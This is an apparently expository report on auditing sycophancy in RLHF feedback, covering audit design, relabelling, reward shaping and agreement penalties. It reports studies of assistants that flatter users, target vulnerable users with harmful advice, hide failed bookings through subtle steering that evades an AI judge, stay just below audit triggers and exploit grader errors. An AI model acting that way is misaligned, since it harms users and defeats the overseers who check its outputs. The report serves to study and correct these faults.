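Strain may push many auditors in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this rater-state bias, meaning that a label reflects the rater's condition as well as the response's merits. They suggest that people worn down by distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In one of their illustrations, strained raters give 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply, which shifts the overall preference by 3 points.

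Shared working conditions also make a large team less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgments of raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These figures and the bias itself are hypothetical. But if the triggers send auditors a high proportion of conversations about personal crises, auditors would be more exposed to the bias than ordinary raters, and the predicted effect would make them lenient towards validation in those same conversations. The warning signs are verdicts that drift during a session, drift mainly on distressing topics, or change for a whole team at once. Second opinions from a separately managed team would help reveal a leaning that the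 auditors share.

How common faults are in the pile can also change an auditor's standards. Psychologists have studied this in medicine and security, where targets can make up well below 1% of cases (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, reports that people who rarely see a target usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people sometimes count more things as targets instead when targets are rare, and that the direction depends partly on whether they learn after each case if they were right.

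Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Experts also distinguished fractures from healthy hips more accurately at both rates. If auditing works similarly, experienced auditors who read only flagged responses will become more willing to find fault. Telling them that every response they read looked suspicious could strengthen this effect. However, the evidence for a difference between experts and novices was modest (p = 0.04), and the study used X-rays rather than text.

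### Mixing in unflagged responses

The developer should mix unflagged responses in with the flagged ones without telling the auditors which are which. The randomly chosen responses already set aside in the audit budget can serve this purpose. Every response should come with the same kind of reference material and go through the same checks, so that auditors can't identify the flagged ones by how they are handled. Gushing replies may still stand out, so the developer should also include some unflagged responses with a similar tone and correct for these additions when calculating overall rates.

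Shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue evenly over both groups, and it lets the developer measure the trigger's precision and recall. Suppose a trigger flags 2,550 of 100,000 responses. Auditors read 500 of the flagged responses and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones, and find faults in 62 of the flagged and 9 of the unflagged. Precision is 62 / 500, or about 12%. Scaling up these rates gives about 316 faulty responses among the 2,550 flagged and 1,754 among the 97,450 unflagged, so recall is 316 / (316 + 1,754), or about 15%.

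The recall figure is rough because it is based on nine cases. With sampling error alone, the true value could be between about 9% and 28%. Auditor errors can also distort the estimate. If auditors wrongly faulted 3% of sound responses, they would report about 24 faults in the unflagged group, and estimated recall would fall to 8%. A second auditor should therefore recheck every response judged faulty, still without knowing which ones were flagged.

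A developer can measure the effect of the label by giving two groups of auditors the same responses and telling only one group that the responses were flagged. If that group finds more faults, the difference comes from the label.

### One audit from start to finish

The glowing reply to the café plan enters the queue because its average rating of 4.8 is 1.4 points higher than its length, format and correctness predict. The four-month figure comes from dividing the plan's opening costs of $20,000 by its monthly surplus of $5,000. Suppose the user also wrote that they were confident about the date.

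The grader compares the plan with local rents and marks the date as invalid. It rates the user as open to correction, because they asked a question, and the harm from wrongly agreeing as high, because they could lose their savings. The reply scores 6, which means explicit validation, so it goes to a human reviewer.

The auditor receives the conversation and the rents, but not the score or the flag. She does the sums before reading the reply. A suitable shop costs $3,500 a month, which cuts the surplus to $1,500, and $20,000 divided by $1,500 is a little over 13 months. The reply calls four months realistic. This settles the verdict, but she runs the other checks to find out why the reply went wrong and why people liked it.

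Three new raters, who have not seen the rents, give the reply an average of 4.6 with its praise and 4.3 without, so most of its appeal comes from the reassurance about the date. The auditor then submits the plan 30 times with no opinion attached, and 26 of the answers point out the missing rent. That falls to 6 of 30 when the user sounds confident and rises to 29 of 30 when the user sounds doubtful. The assistant can find the error but usually doesn't mention it to a user who sounds confident.

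Finally, three other raters learn that after four months the café would have recovered only $6,000 of its $20,000. They rate the reply 1.7 on average.

If the $5,000 surplus had already allowed for rent, the auditor would have judged the reply sound. If the reply had also called an ordinary plan one of the best it had ever seen, the verdict would have been sound but padded with praise. As it is, the auditor records the following entry, which the developer can use to decide how training should treat the reply.

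| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Faulty |
| Fault | Confirms a four-month timetable that leaves out rent |
| Evidence | Rent of $3,500 a month puts break-even at just over 13 months |
| Praise | Undeserved, but removing it would not correct the answer |
| Opinion reversal | Mentions the rent in 26 of 30 neutral runs and 6 of 30 with a confident user |
| Rating after the outcome | 1.7, compared with 4.8 originally |
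| Harm if the user relies on it | High |

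## Using audit results in training, and how the model adapts

If the auditor had found the café reply sound, the developer would keep its label and train on it as usual. Because the auditor found it faulty, the developer can correct that label, correct similar ones, or change how training turns approval into reward. Each of these options affects what the next version of the assistant learns to write, which may include faults that the audit doesn't catch.

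### Correcting the votes

A reward model learns from many votes, so correcting some of them matters only as far as it shifts the totals. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one response wrongly endorses the user's claim and the other corrects it, and raters preferred the endorsement in 73 of them. Auditors catch 12 of those 73, matching the 16% recall calculated earlier for flattery that adds 1 standard deviation to approval. The table compares ways to treat the 12 pairs. The last column assumes that the model endorsed the claim half the time before training and that λ is 0.5.

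| Treatment of the 12 pairs | Wins for endorsement and correction | Score gap | Endorsements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels | 73 to 27 | 0.99 | 88% |
| Halve their weight | 67 to 27 | 0.91 | 86% |
| Drop them | 61 to 27 | 0.82 | 84% |
| Keep them, and add 12 new pairs won by a correction | 73 to 39 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Reverse the labels | 61 to 39 | 0.45 | 71% |
| Reverse the labels, and add 36 new pairs won by a correction | 61 to 75 | −0.21 | 40% |

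Only the last treatment stops endorsements from becoming more common. The others leave the 61 mistakes that auditors missed in the majority.

Reversing a label has the largest effect per audit, but it is appropriate only if the losing response deserved to win. That is true of the café pair, because Response B mentions the rent. But in HH-RLHF, annotators who reread the harmlessness pairs often judged both responses bad, and reversing such a pair would train the reward model to prefer a different fault. The auditor therefore has to read the losing response too. If it is also bad, the developer can drop the pair, or have someone write a better response and pair it with each of the original two.

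Wrongly reversing a label also does about twice as much damage as wrongly dropping it. If auditors are right in 90% of similar cases, the developer can count the pair as 0.9 of a win for the correction and 0.1 for the endorsement. Lowering a vote's weight makes more sense when the vote carries little information, as with PRISM's inconsistent ratings.

New pairs teach the most when the two responses differ only in the fault. In the formatting experiment described earlier, about 500 pairs that differed only by a list were enough to shift the formatting preference of a reward model trained on some 72,000 pairs. For the café, the developer could pair two equally warm replies, only one of which mentions the missing rent. A second pair should use a plan that includes rent, with the reply that accepts the timetable marked as better. Without pairs of the second kind, the reward model might learn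 to favor disagreement even when the plan is sound.

The same method works for a response that the auditor found sound but padded with praise. The developer keeps the original pair, in which this response is preferred, and adds a pair in which the version without the praise is preferred to the padded one. The developer should then test the reward model for side effects, such as the stronger bias toward lists that OffsetBias developed.

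### Finding other votes with the same fault

Since auditors miss most faulty votes, a developer needs a way to extend their findings to similar pairs. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could help. It converts the difference between two responses into a list of numbers, then learns to represent each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which the feature is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for length.

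The tool identifies what raters like without anyone having to guess in advance. The largest effect it found in Chatbot Arena was that refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly correct, and the winning response often contained unsafe material.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the relabeled data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard set of comparisons. The reward model picked the safe response 8.9% of the time with the original labels, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 46.2% of the time with 1,000 labels reversed. Its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original's margin of error.

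This is good evidence that relabelling a selected group can repair a reward model with little downside. But the researchers did not train an assistant on the repaired reward, and wrongful refusal is easier to recognize than flattery. The tool takes only the responses as input, because adding the prompts did not improve its predictions, so it can detect a validating tone but not whether the user deserved validation. The closest feature to flattery was in Community Alignment, where responses that were optimistic and left out criticism won 12 points more often. Reversing all those votes would also penalize optimism about good plans.

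A strong preference can be harmless, too. Community Alignment's annotators marked down responses about environmental sustainability by 34 points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the subject only because it was irrelevant to the question. A developer who mistook this for hostility to environmentalism and reversed the votes would train an assistant to bring up sustainability even when it is irrelevant.

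The tool is therefore better for finding groups to audit than for deciding which labels to reverse. Auditors could read a sample from the optimistic group, and the developer could then reverse only the votes where a claim-checking grader and the sample both point to a fault. Some flattery would still go undetected, because the features captured on average only 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

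### Limiting what extra approval can earn

A developer can also change the reward instead of the votes. With a cap, any score above a fixed limit counts as the limit, so once a response reaches it, pleasing the rater more does not increase the reward.

In the earlier example, corrections always score 1, while flattery usually scores 0 but occasionally scores 5. Training at λ = 1 raises flattery from 50% to 85% of responses. Capping scores at 1 removes the advantage of the few very high scores, and flattery falls to 30%.

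But a cap limits high scores regardless of what earned them. If the labels in the example were swapped, so that a few excellent corrections scored 5 and flattery consistently scored 1, training without a cap would raise corrections to 85%, and the same cap would push them down to 30%. The developer needs an audit of the top scores before capping to learn which case applies.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting rewards. They trained a small language model with 2 billion parameters and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether its responses had improved. Lower fixed ceilings reduced reward hacking. The best results came from a curve that flattens gradually:

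reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score)))

The reference score is the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the reward is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response. The reward is 0.73 if the new response scores 1 point higher, 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher and 0.99 if it scores 5 points higher.

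| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Flattening curve | 70.8% |

These win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length. Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the average score, so the upper limit rose as the model learned to get inflated scores.

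Fu and colleagues report that the flattening curve mainly prevented collapse, giving developers more time to stop training before quality fell, and did little to improve the best version reached during training. One of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse even with raw scores. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, a training method that does not use a separate model to predict future rewards.

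A flattening curve also keeps responses in the same order. If a correction scores 1 point above the reference and flattery scores 3 points above it, flattery still scores 0.22 higher after flattening. Fu and colleagues set λ to 0.005, and at that value the ideal trained model would give the flattering response almost every time. The curve weakens the pull toward flattery during training but doesn't reverse it. Their tests would not have shown this clearly, because language-model judges rate flattery higher than people do, and two of the researchers judged only 200 comparisons for the human check.

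Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that limiting rewards is not enough, because a developer also has to decide how to distribute rewards below the limit. They worry that a mild reward cannot overcome a starting model's bad habits. In their example, the model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With λ = 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

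They prove that, under a fixed limit, the best reward is all or nothing. A response earns the maximum if its value to the user exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The threshold for each prompt is the average value that the trained model ends up delivering. This could help a developer whose starting model usually endorses mistaken plans, since a mild preference for corrections would leave most of the endorsements in place. But the proof assumes that the scores measure what the user really values. If raters approve of the flattering café reply, it earns the maximum. The method would therefore have to use audited quality, which is available for only a few responses.

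*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) addresses small advantages, which caps don't affect, by grouping responses with nearly equal scores and treating them as tied. In one example, the reward included a bonus for hedging, and training on raw scores made the model hedge far too much. With grouped scores, it hedged less and settled on a sensible response. Grouping could also hide the slight preference for agreeable responses in Chatbot Arena, about 0.36 points, but it would hide real quality differences of the same size. Grouping sometimes made reward models less accurate at choosing the better response.

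### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty than one on high approval itself. It applies only when the user holds a false belief and the response endorses it:

corrected score = score − c × A

A is 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for any other response. The size of the penalty is

c = max(0, λ × log(W_agree / W_correct))

where log is the natural logarithm, and W_agree and W_correct are the average training weights, e^(score/λ), of the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses.

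The formula follows from the fact that ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by W_agree / W_correct. Subtracting c from every agreeing response's score divides W_agree by e^(c/λ), and the formula gives the value of c that makes the two averages equal. In the example with a few very appealing flatteries, W_agree is 15.7 and W_correct is 2.7 at λ = 1, so c is 1.76 and flattery stays at 50% of responses. At λ = 5, the corrections have the larger average weight, so training would reduce flattery anyway and the penalty is zero.

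Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest correction that works. Among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did, it produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. Part of that divergence comes from the split between agreeing and correcting responses, and the rest comes from changes within each group. Changes within a group increase the divergence without reducing agreement, so the closest model has none. The correction therefore scales down the probabilities of all agreeing responses by the same factor, as a constant penalty does, and only until agreement returns to its original rate.

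Because of the same property, the penalty stops flattery from increasing but doesn't reduce it in an assistant that was already sycophantic. Training can also still shift the assistant towards the most appealing flattery. In the example, the flatteries that score 5 make up 10% of all flattery before training and 94% afterwards, even though the total has not changed. If the most appealing flattery is also the most harmful, the assistant gets worse while its rate of agreement stays the same.

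Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can rise on relationship questions if it falls by as much on trivia.

Both versions need a detector that recognizes false beliefs and agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes, especially since people often express agreement through framing or omission. False alarms also do harm, because they penalize sound responses. Meta's grader wrongly flagged one sound response in seven, and training with a penalty of 1.76 at λ = 1 would make the flagged ones nearly six times rarer relative to other sound responses. Audits can supply examples for training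 the detector and measuring its errors.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal penalty. They cited a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues left open whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

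### Filtering in simulated conversations

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes faulty examples and keeps training on approval. Their experiments with ticket booking and with vulnerable users, mentioned earlier, belong to a larger set of four simulated settings:

- Users in therapy-like conversations want support for a harmful habit.
- Users ask for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of their sight.
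- Users wonder whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as skipping medication after a transplant.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

The assistant started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers took the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, trained the assistant on both, and collected new conversations with the trained version. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use, lying about bookings and praising political violence.

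One comparison shows how the assistant targeted the vulnerable 2% of users in the therapy setting. In two conversations, the same restaurant owner confessed to shouting at his staff and wife. When his profile described him as independent, the assistant helped him look for the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the assistant told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

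In further tests where half of the users rewarded harm, the assistant learned to target people whose profiles mentioned the colour red instead of the word "gullible". When the two groups opened with identical messages and had no profiles, it used their later replies to tell them apart, though less reliably. In that case, about 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

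The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

In the other, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the best-rated conversations and vetoed those it classified as harmful. This resembles an audit of highly approved responses. The researchers tried three versions, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low threshold for a veto. In all three, they dropped the vetoed conversations. In a fourth version, they used them as bad examples, which is similar to reversing a label.

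The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the advantages of the finer scale and the bad examples were not additive. In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The user never learned about the error, and this kind of deception is harder to notice than a false confirmation.

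Williams and colleagues found two reasons for the weak results. In the booking and action-advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, although the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed.

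The second result shows the weakness of dropping examples while leaving the reward alone. Suppose a judge vetoes every response that scores 6 on Meta's agreement scale, which means explicit validation. If users reward validation, the best-rated responses left will mostly score 5, and training will push toward those. (Meta's filter on heart data also achieved little, but there the main problem was good refusals that users had not rewarded.)

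The settings were artificial. The booking tool always failed, harmful choices always turned out pleasantly for the user, and no real people took part. A stronger judge, or a human with a tool log, would catch more faults. The experiment still shows that a filter can change the form of a fault without removing it, so a drop in the original fault is not enough to show that the filter worked.

### How unequal checking changes the answers

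Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, examine the effect of checking in a mathematical model where agreement earns no reward. A company advertises its assistant as highly reliable, but the assistant is less reliable than advertised on one user's topic. The user doesn't know this, and the company wants her to keep believing the advertisement. She has her own estimate and can sometimes check the assistant's answer against the truth. The company decides in advance how the assistant will turn its best estimate into an answer.

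An assistant with strong evidence often gives answers far from what the user expected. If an assistant with weak evidence is honest, its answers stay closer to the user's estimate, which reveals that its evidence is weak. So if the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company's best policy is to exaggerate by multiplying each answer's departure from her estimate by a fixed factor.

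In the paper's numerical example, a reliable assistant gives 97% of the weight to its evidence and 3% to the user's estimate, while the actual assistant gives its evidence only 30%. The formulas then give an exaggeration factor of 1.80 without checks, 1.19 if she checks a quarter of the answers and 1.06 if she checks them all. Suppose a café owner expects to break even after 4 months and the assistant's best estimate is 13. In these three cases the assistant would answer 20.2, 14.7 and 13.6 months, so more checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

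The result changes if she checks surprising answers more often. The weaker assistant's answers tend to miss the truth by more even when they are honest, so each check hurts its reputation, and answers that avoid checks become more attractive. If the chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches her estimate and rises toward 25% as answers become more surprising, the company's best policy moves about 85% of answers toward what she already believes. Cheng and Reshidi also prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best policy.

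This theory covers one numerical question and a company that cares only about looking reliable. It has no experimental test, but many people do read the way it describes, accepting what they expected and looking up what surprises them.

An audit of well-liked responses reverses that pattern, since agreement would attract the most checks. Cheng and Reshidi do not analyse this case, but their formula suggests what would happen. The distribution of answers that the company aims for is proportional to

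share a reliable assistant would give × e^(−D × chance of a check)

where D is the average damage that one check does to an honest but weaker assistant. In the numerical example, D is about 9.6. If the user checked a quarter of the answers that matched her estimate and none of the surprising ones, the matching answers would count for only about one-eleventh as much relative to the others. The company would then exaggerate more than under equal checking, and its assistant would tend to contradict the user.

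Audits in training can create a similar pull, even though a developer's goals differ from those of the company in the model. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time whether it agrees or disagrees with the user, and loses 4 points of reward for each fault an auditor finds. If auditors read 50% of agreeing responses and 2% of disagreeing ones, it loses an average of 0.40 points when it agrees and 0.016 when it disagrees. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.36 points by which Chatbot Arena's voters favour agreeable responses, so training would favour disagreement even though it is no more accurate.

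So a flag can affect the reward indirectly, even though it doesn't change any labels itself. The developer could penalize faults more heavily in responses that are rarely audited, but the penalty for a fault in a disagreeing response would have to be 100 points to even things out, and such rare, enormous penalties would make training erratic. It would be better to use the audits to train a detector for faulty responses, then apply the same correction to every response of that kind, whether or not it was flagged. The detector therefore needs examples of wrongful disagreement as well as wrongful agreement.

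### Auditing over several rounds

The model can also learn to stay below a fixed trigger. If auditors read only responses whose excess approval is above 2 standard deviations, flattery that adds 1.9 keeps its full reward. After a few rounds of training and collecting new votes, much of the remaining flattery may sit just below the threshold. This is less likely if the chance of an audit rises gradually, for example from 2% at average approval to 50% at the top, because flattery at any level could then be audited.

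Changing the trigger between rounds also helps. A developer might rely mainly on excess approval in one round, on conflicts with tool logs in the next, and on answers that change with the user's opinion in the third. The assistant that talked people out of booking would have passed a check for false confirmations, but a search for tool errors not reported to the user would have found it.

The random audits recommended earlier show whether a fault has moved from flagged to unflagged responses. Suppose auditors first find faults in 12.4% of 2,550 flagged responses and 1.8% of 97,450 unflagged ones, or about 2,070 faulty responses in all. After a round of corrections, the rates are 3% and 2.6%. The fault rate among flagged responses has fallen sharply, but the total number of faulty responses has risen to about 2,610.

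Auditors could easily miss this rise if they checked only a small random sample. Among 500 unflagged responses, they would expect to find 9 faults before the change and 13 after it, a difference that chance could explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, they would need to check about 5,300 responses in each round. An automated first pass that clears 84% of responses would leave about 850 per round for people to read.

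The final test should use data that the correction never touched. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant with added safety data, and it was still harmful in therapy conversations. But it beat the original model on standard tests of sycophancy (0.06 compared with 0.14, where lower is better) and toxicity (0.04 compared with 0.12). A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that training had made the assistant safer.

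Held-out test data must resemble the conversations that the assistant learned from, because a fault that affects only a few users may not appear on general test questions. Before training, the developer can set aside 5% of real conversations, plus extra ones from vulnerable users, and not use them in the triggers, the detector or the reward model. Auditors then judge the new assistant's replies to these conversations. They should use a different grader from the one that supplied the penalty, since training may have taught the assistant to exploit that grader's mistakes.

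The assistant's stated reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason before answering, the reasoning mostly justified the behaviour that training had rewarded.

If the developer also uses votes to compare finished assistants, those votes need the same correction as the training data. Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's ratings after reversing the votes against refusals, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without this correction, an assistant that had learned to refuse dangerous requests or correct mistaken users could lose to the version it was meant to replace.

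## What the filter costs in helpfulness

People usually like a response because it is good, so a filter that flags well-liked responses will often flag good ones. Even the heart reactions in Meta's data tended to go to helpful responses. Filtering on approval can take up auditors' time, remove good training examples, make the assistant less likely to agree when it should, and drive customers away. The developer can estimate the auditing time and the number of lost examples in advance, but has to train the assistant to find out whether it has become cold or contrarian, and release it to find out which customers leave.

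### Five minutes an audit

The time spent on audits depends on how strongly flattery raises approval. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 100,000 responses flatter the user, and we can assume each audit takes five minutes.

| | Flattery adds 3 standard deviations | Flattery adds 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 1,130 | 2,550 |
| Flattering | 1,000 | 320 |
| Sound | 130 | 2,230 |
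| Time to audit them all | 94 hours | 212 hours |
| Time per flattering response found | 6 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time per sound response saved | 43 minutes | 6 minutes |

Developers could instead delete every flagged response automatically, which takes no auditors' time but discards every sound response above the cut-off. If flattery adds 3 standard deviations, this cuts the share of flattering responses in the dataset from 2% to 1% and loses only 130 sound ones. If raters can judge quality at all, though, those 130 include some of the best examples in the dataset. An audit also gives the developer grounds to reverse a label instead of dropping the pair. The audit takes 94 hours, which is less than three weeks' work for one person, so most developers should pay for it.

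If flattery adds only 1 standard deviation, automatic deletion is not worthwhile, because it removes seven sound responses for every flattering one and reduces flattery only from 2% to 1.7% of the dataset. Auditing is slow in this case, but software can do much of it. A first pass by software with the error rates of Meta's grader would leave about 640 responses for people to read, which would take 53 hours.

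A developer who doesn't know how strong flattery's effect is can audit 100 flagged responses in a little over eight hours. About 88 of them will be faulty if flattery adds 3 standard deviations, and about 13 if it adds 1.

Five minutes per audit is a guess. It may be enough to check a café's rent, but evaluators in the experiment on misleading answers had ten minutes for each program and still accepted many wrong ones. If each audit takes 20 minutes, the totals rise to 377 and 850 hours.

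Asking more raters would take longer than an audit and give the developer less information, because votes show only what raters like. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many votes are needed to estimate the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A pair needs 35 votes if 90% of raters prefer one response, and 97 if they are evenly split. At a minute a vote, 35 votes take as long as seven audits.

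### Throwing away the clearest examples

Lin and colleagues' main result is a reason for caution about deleting the best-liked responses. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score both responses in every training pair. They then ranked the pairs by the gap between the two scores and trained new reward models on subsets containing the top 40% to 90%, and others on random subsets of the same sizes for comparison. They used each reward model to train an assistant, and GPT-4 compared the assistant's responses with the ones that crowdworkers had preferred. The table shows how often each assistant won.

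| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The researchers picked the best subset sizes after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gains, but selecting pairs with large gaps beat random selection at nearly every size. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps got fewer than half of the test pairs right. Deleting the best-liked responses also shifts a dataset toward smaller gaps, but much less, because flagging 1% to 3% of responses leaves most of the large gaps in place.

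Lin and colleagues explain the result by the way datasets record votes. Most pairs have a single vote, which training treats as a certain win even if 40% of raters would have voted the other way. Let p be the share of raters who would choose the winner. If the reward model predicts p correctly, the squared error in the loss for one pair is

error = (1 − p)² × (log(p / (1 − p)))²

The error is 0.026 at p = 0.6, 0.077 at p = 0.8 and 0.002 at p = 0.99. Very lopsided pairs are the most accurate, as the researchers argue. But the error is larger for moderate preferences than for near-ties, which the researchers miss because they average the two factors separately.

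GPT-4 also judged 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the crowdworkers' votes 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time on the 20% with the smallest.

All of this measures how accurately the data record raters' taste. If 99% of raters would choose the flattering café reply, the formula treats that pair as excellent data. GPT-4's verdicts can't show whether quality also improved, because language-model judges tend to favor flattery. Lin and colleagues did test the reward models on a standard set of questions about sycophancy, and training on large gaps did not make them more sycophantic overall, though the results varied a lot with subset size.

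If most of these pairs are right and they also teach the most, it makes sense to both keep and audit them. Deleting them would remove the clearest examples, while leaving the wrong ones uncorrected would teach flattery very effectively. An experiment could test this by training one assistant on all the original pairs, one without the 2,500 pairs with the largest gaps, and one on all the pairs after auditors had corrected those 2,500. People with reference material would then judge the assistants' answers. If the assistant trained on the corrected data did no better than the one trained on all the original pairs, the audits would not have been worth the time.

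A model can learn the wrong habit from a dataset in which every example is sound. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the right answer and the assistant confirms it. Models trained on these examples also learn to confirm wrong answers. An audit of each example would find nothing to remove, so the developer has to add conversations in which the user is wrong.

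### Warm models, cold models and GPT-5

If auditors reject many flattering responses, the assistant may also become less warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest that a less warm assistant need not be less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

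The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The average increase was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length, so shorter answers explained little of it. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed in all but one small model, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

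As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm causes these errors, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

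Users may still object to a colder assistant, as many did in August 2025 when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes complaints that ChatGPT's answers had become shorter and less engaging. OpenAI soon let Plus subscribers return to GPT-4o, according to an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduced. A week later the company said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes OpenAI's promise of small touches like "Good question", "not flattery", and its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

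Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer also complained that "Great question!" was appearing in the warmer version's responses.

The complaints about GPT-5 are poor evidence that users wanted flattery. People also found it slow and disliked its prompt limits, and on launch day a fault in the system that chose between models made it seem "way dumber", in OpenAI's words. An assistant can also annoy people by sounding cold while still telling them they were right in a quarrel. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and its tone was colder, but Ye and colleagues report that it remained substantially sycophantic when giving personal advice.

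Tone is at least easy to adjust. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a more conversational default in January, a more measured one in February and fewer caveats in March. Users can also set the warmth themselves, so a developer could use training to correct errors and leave the tone to each user. But a warmth setting may affect accuracy too. When Ibrahim and colleagues merely instructed models to be warm, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on questions where the user held a false belief. Developers should check accuracy at every setting they offer.

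### Assistants that resist correct users

Training against sycophancy can also produce an assistant that rejects valid corrections. Beigi, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), using 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. They added a message in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. In a separate test, they measured how often models answered correctly when the user's question contained an error.

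| Method | Mistral: correct despite user's error | Mistral: accepts valid correction | Qwen2.5: correct despite user's error | Qwen2.5: accepts valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to resist false claims | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

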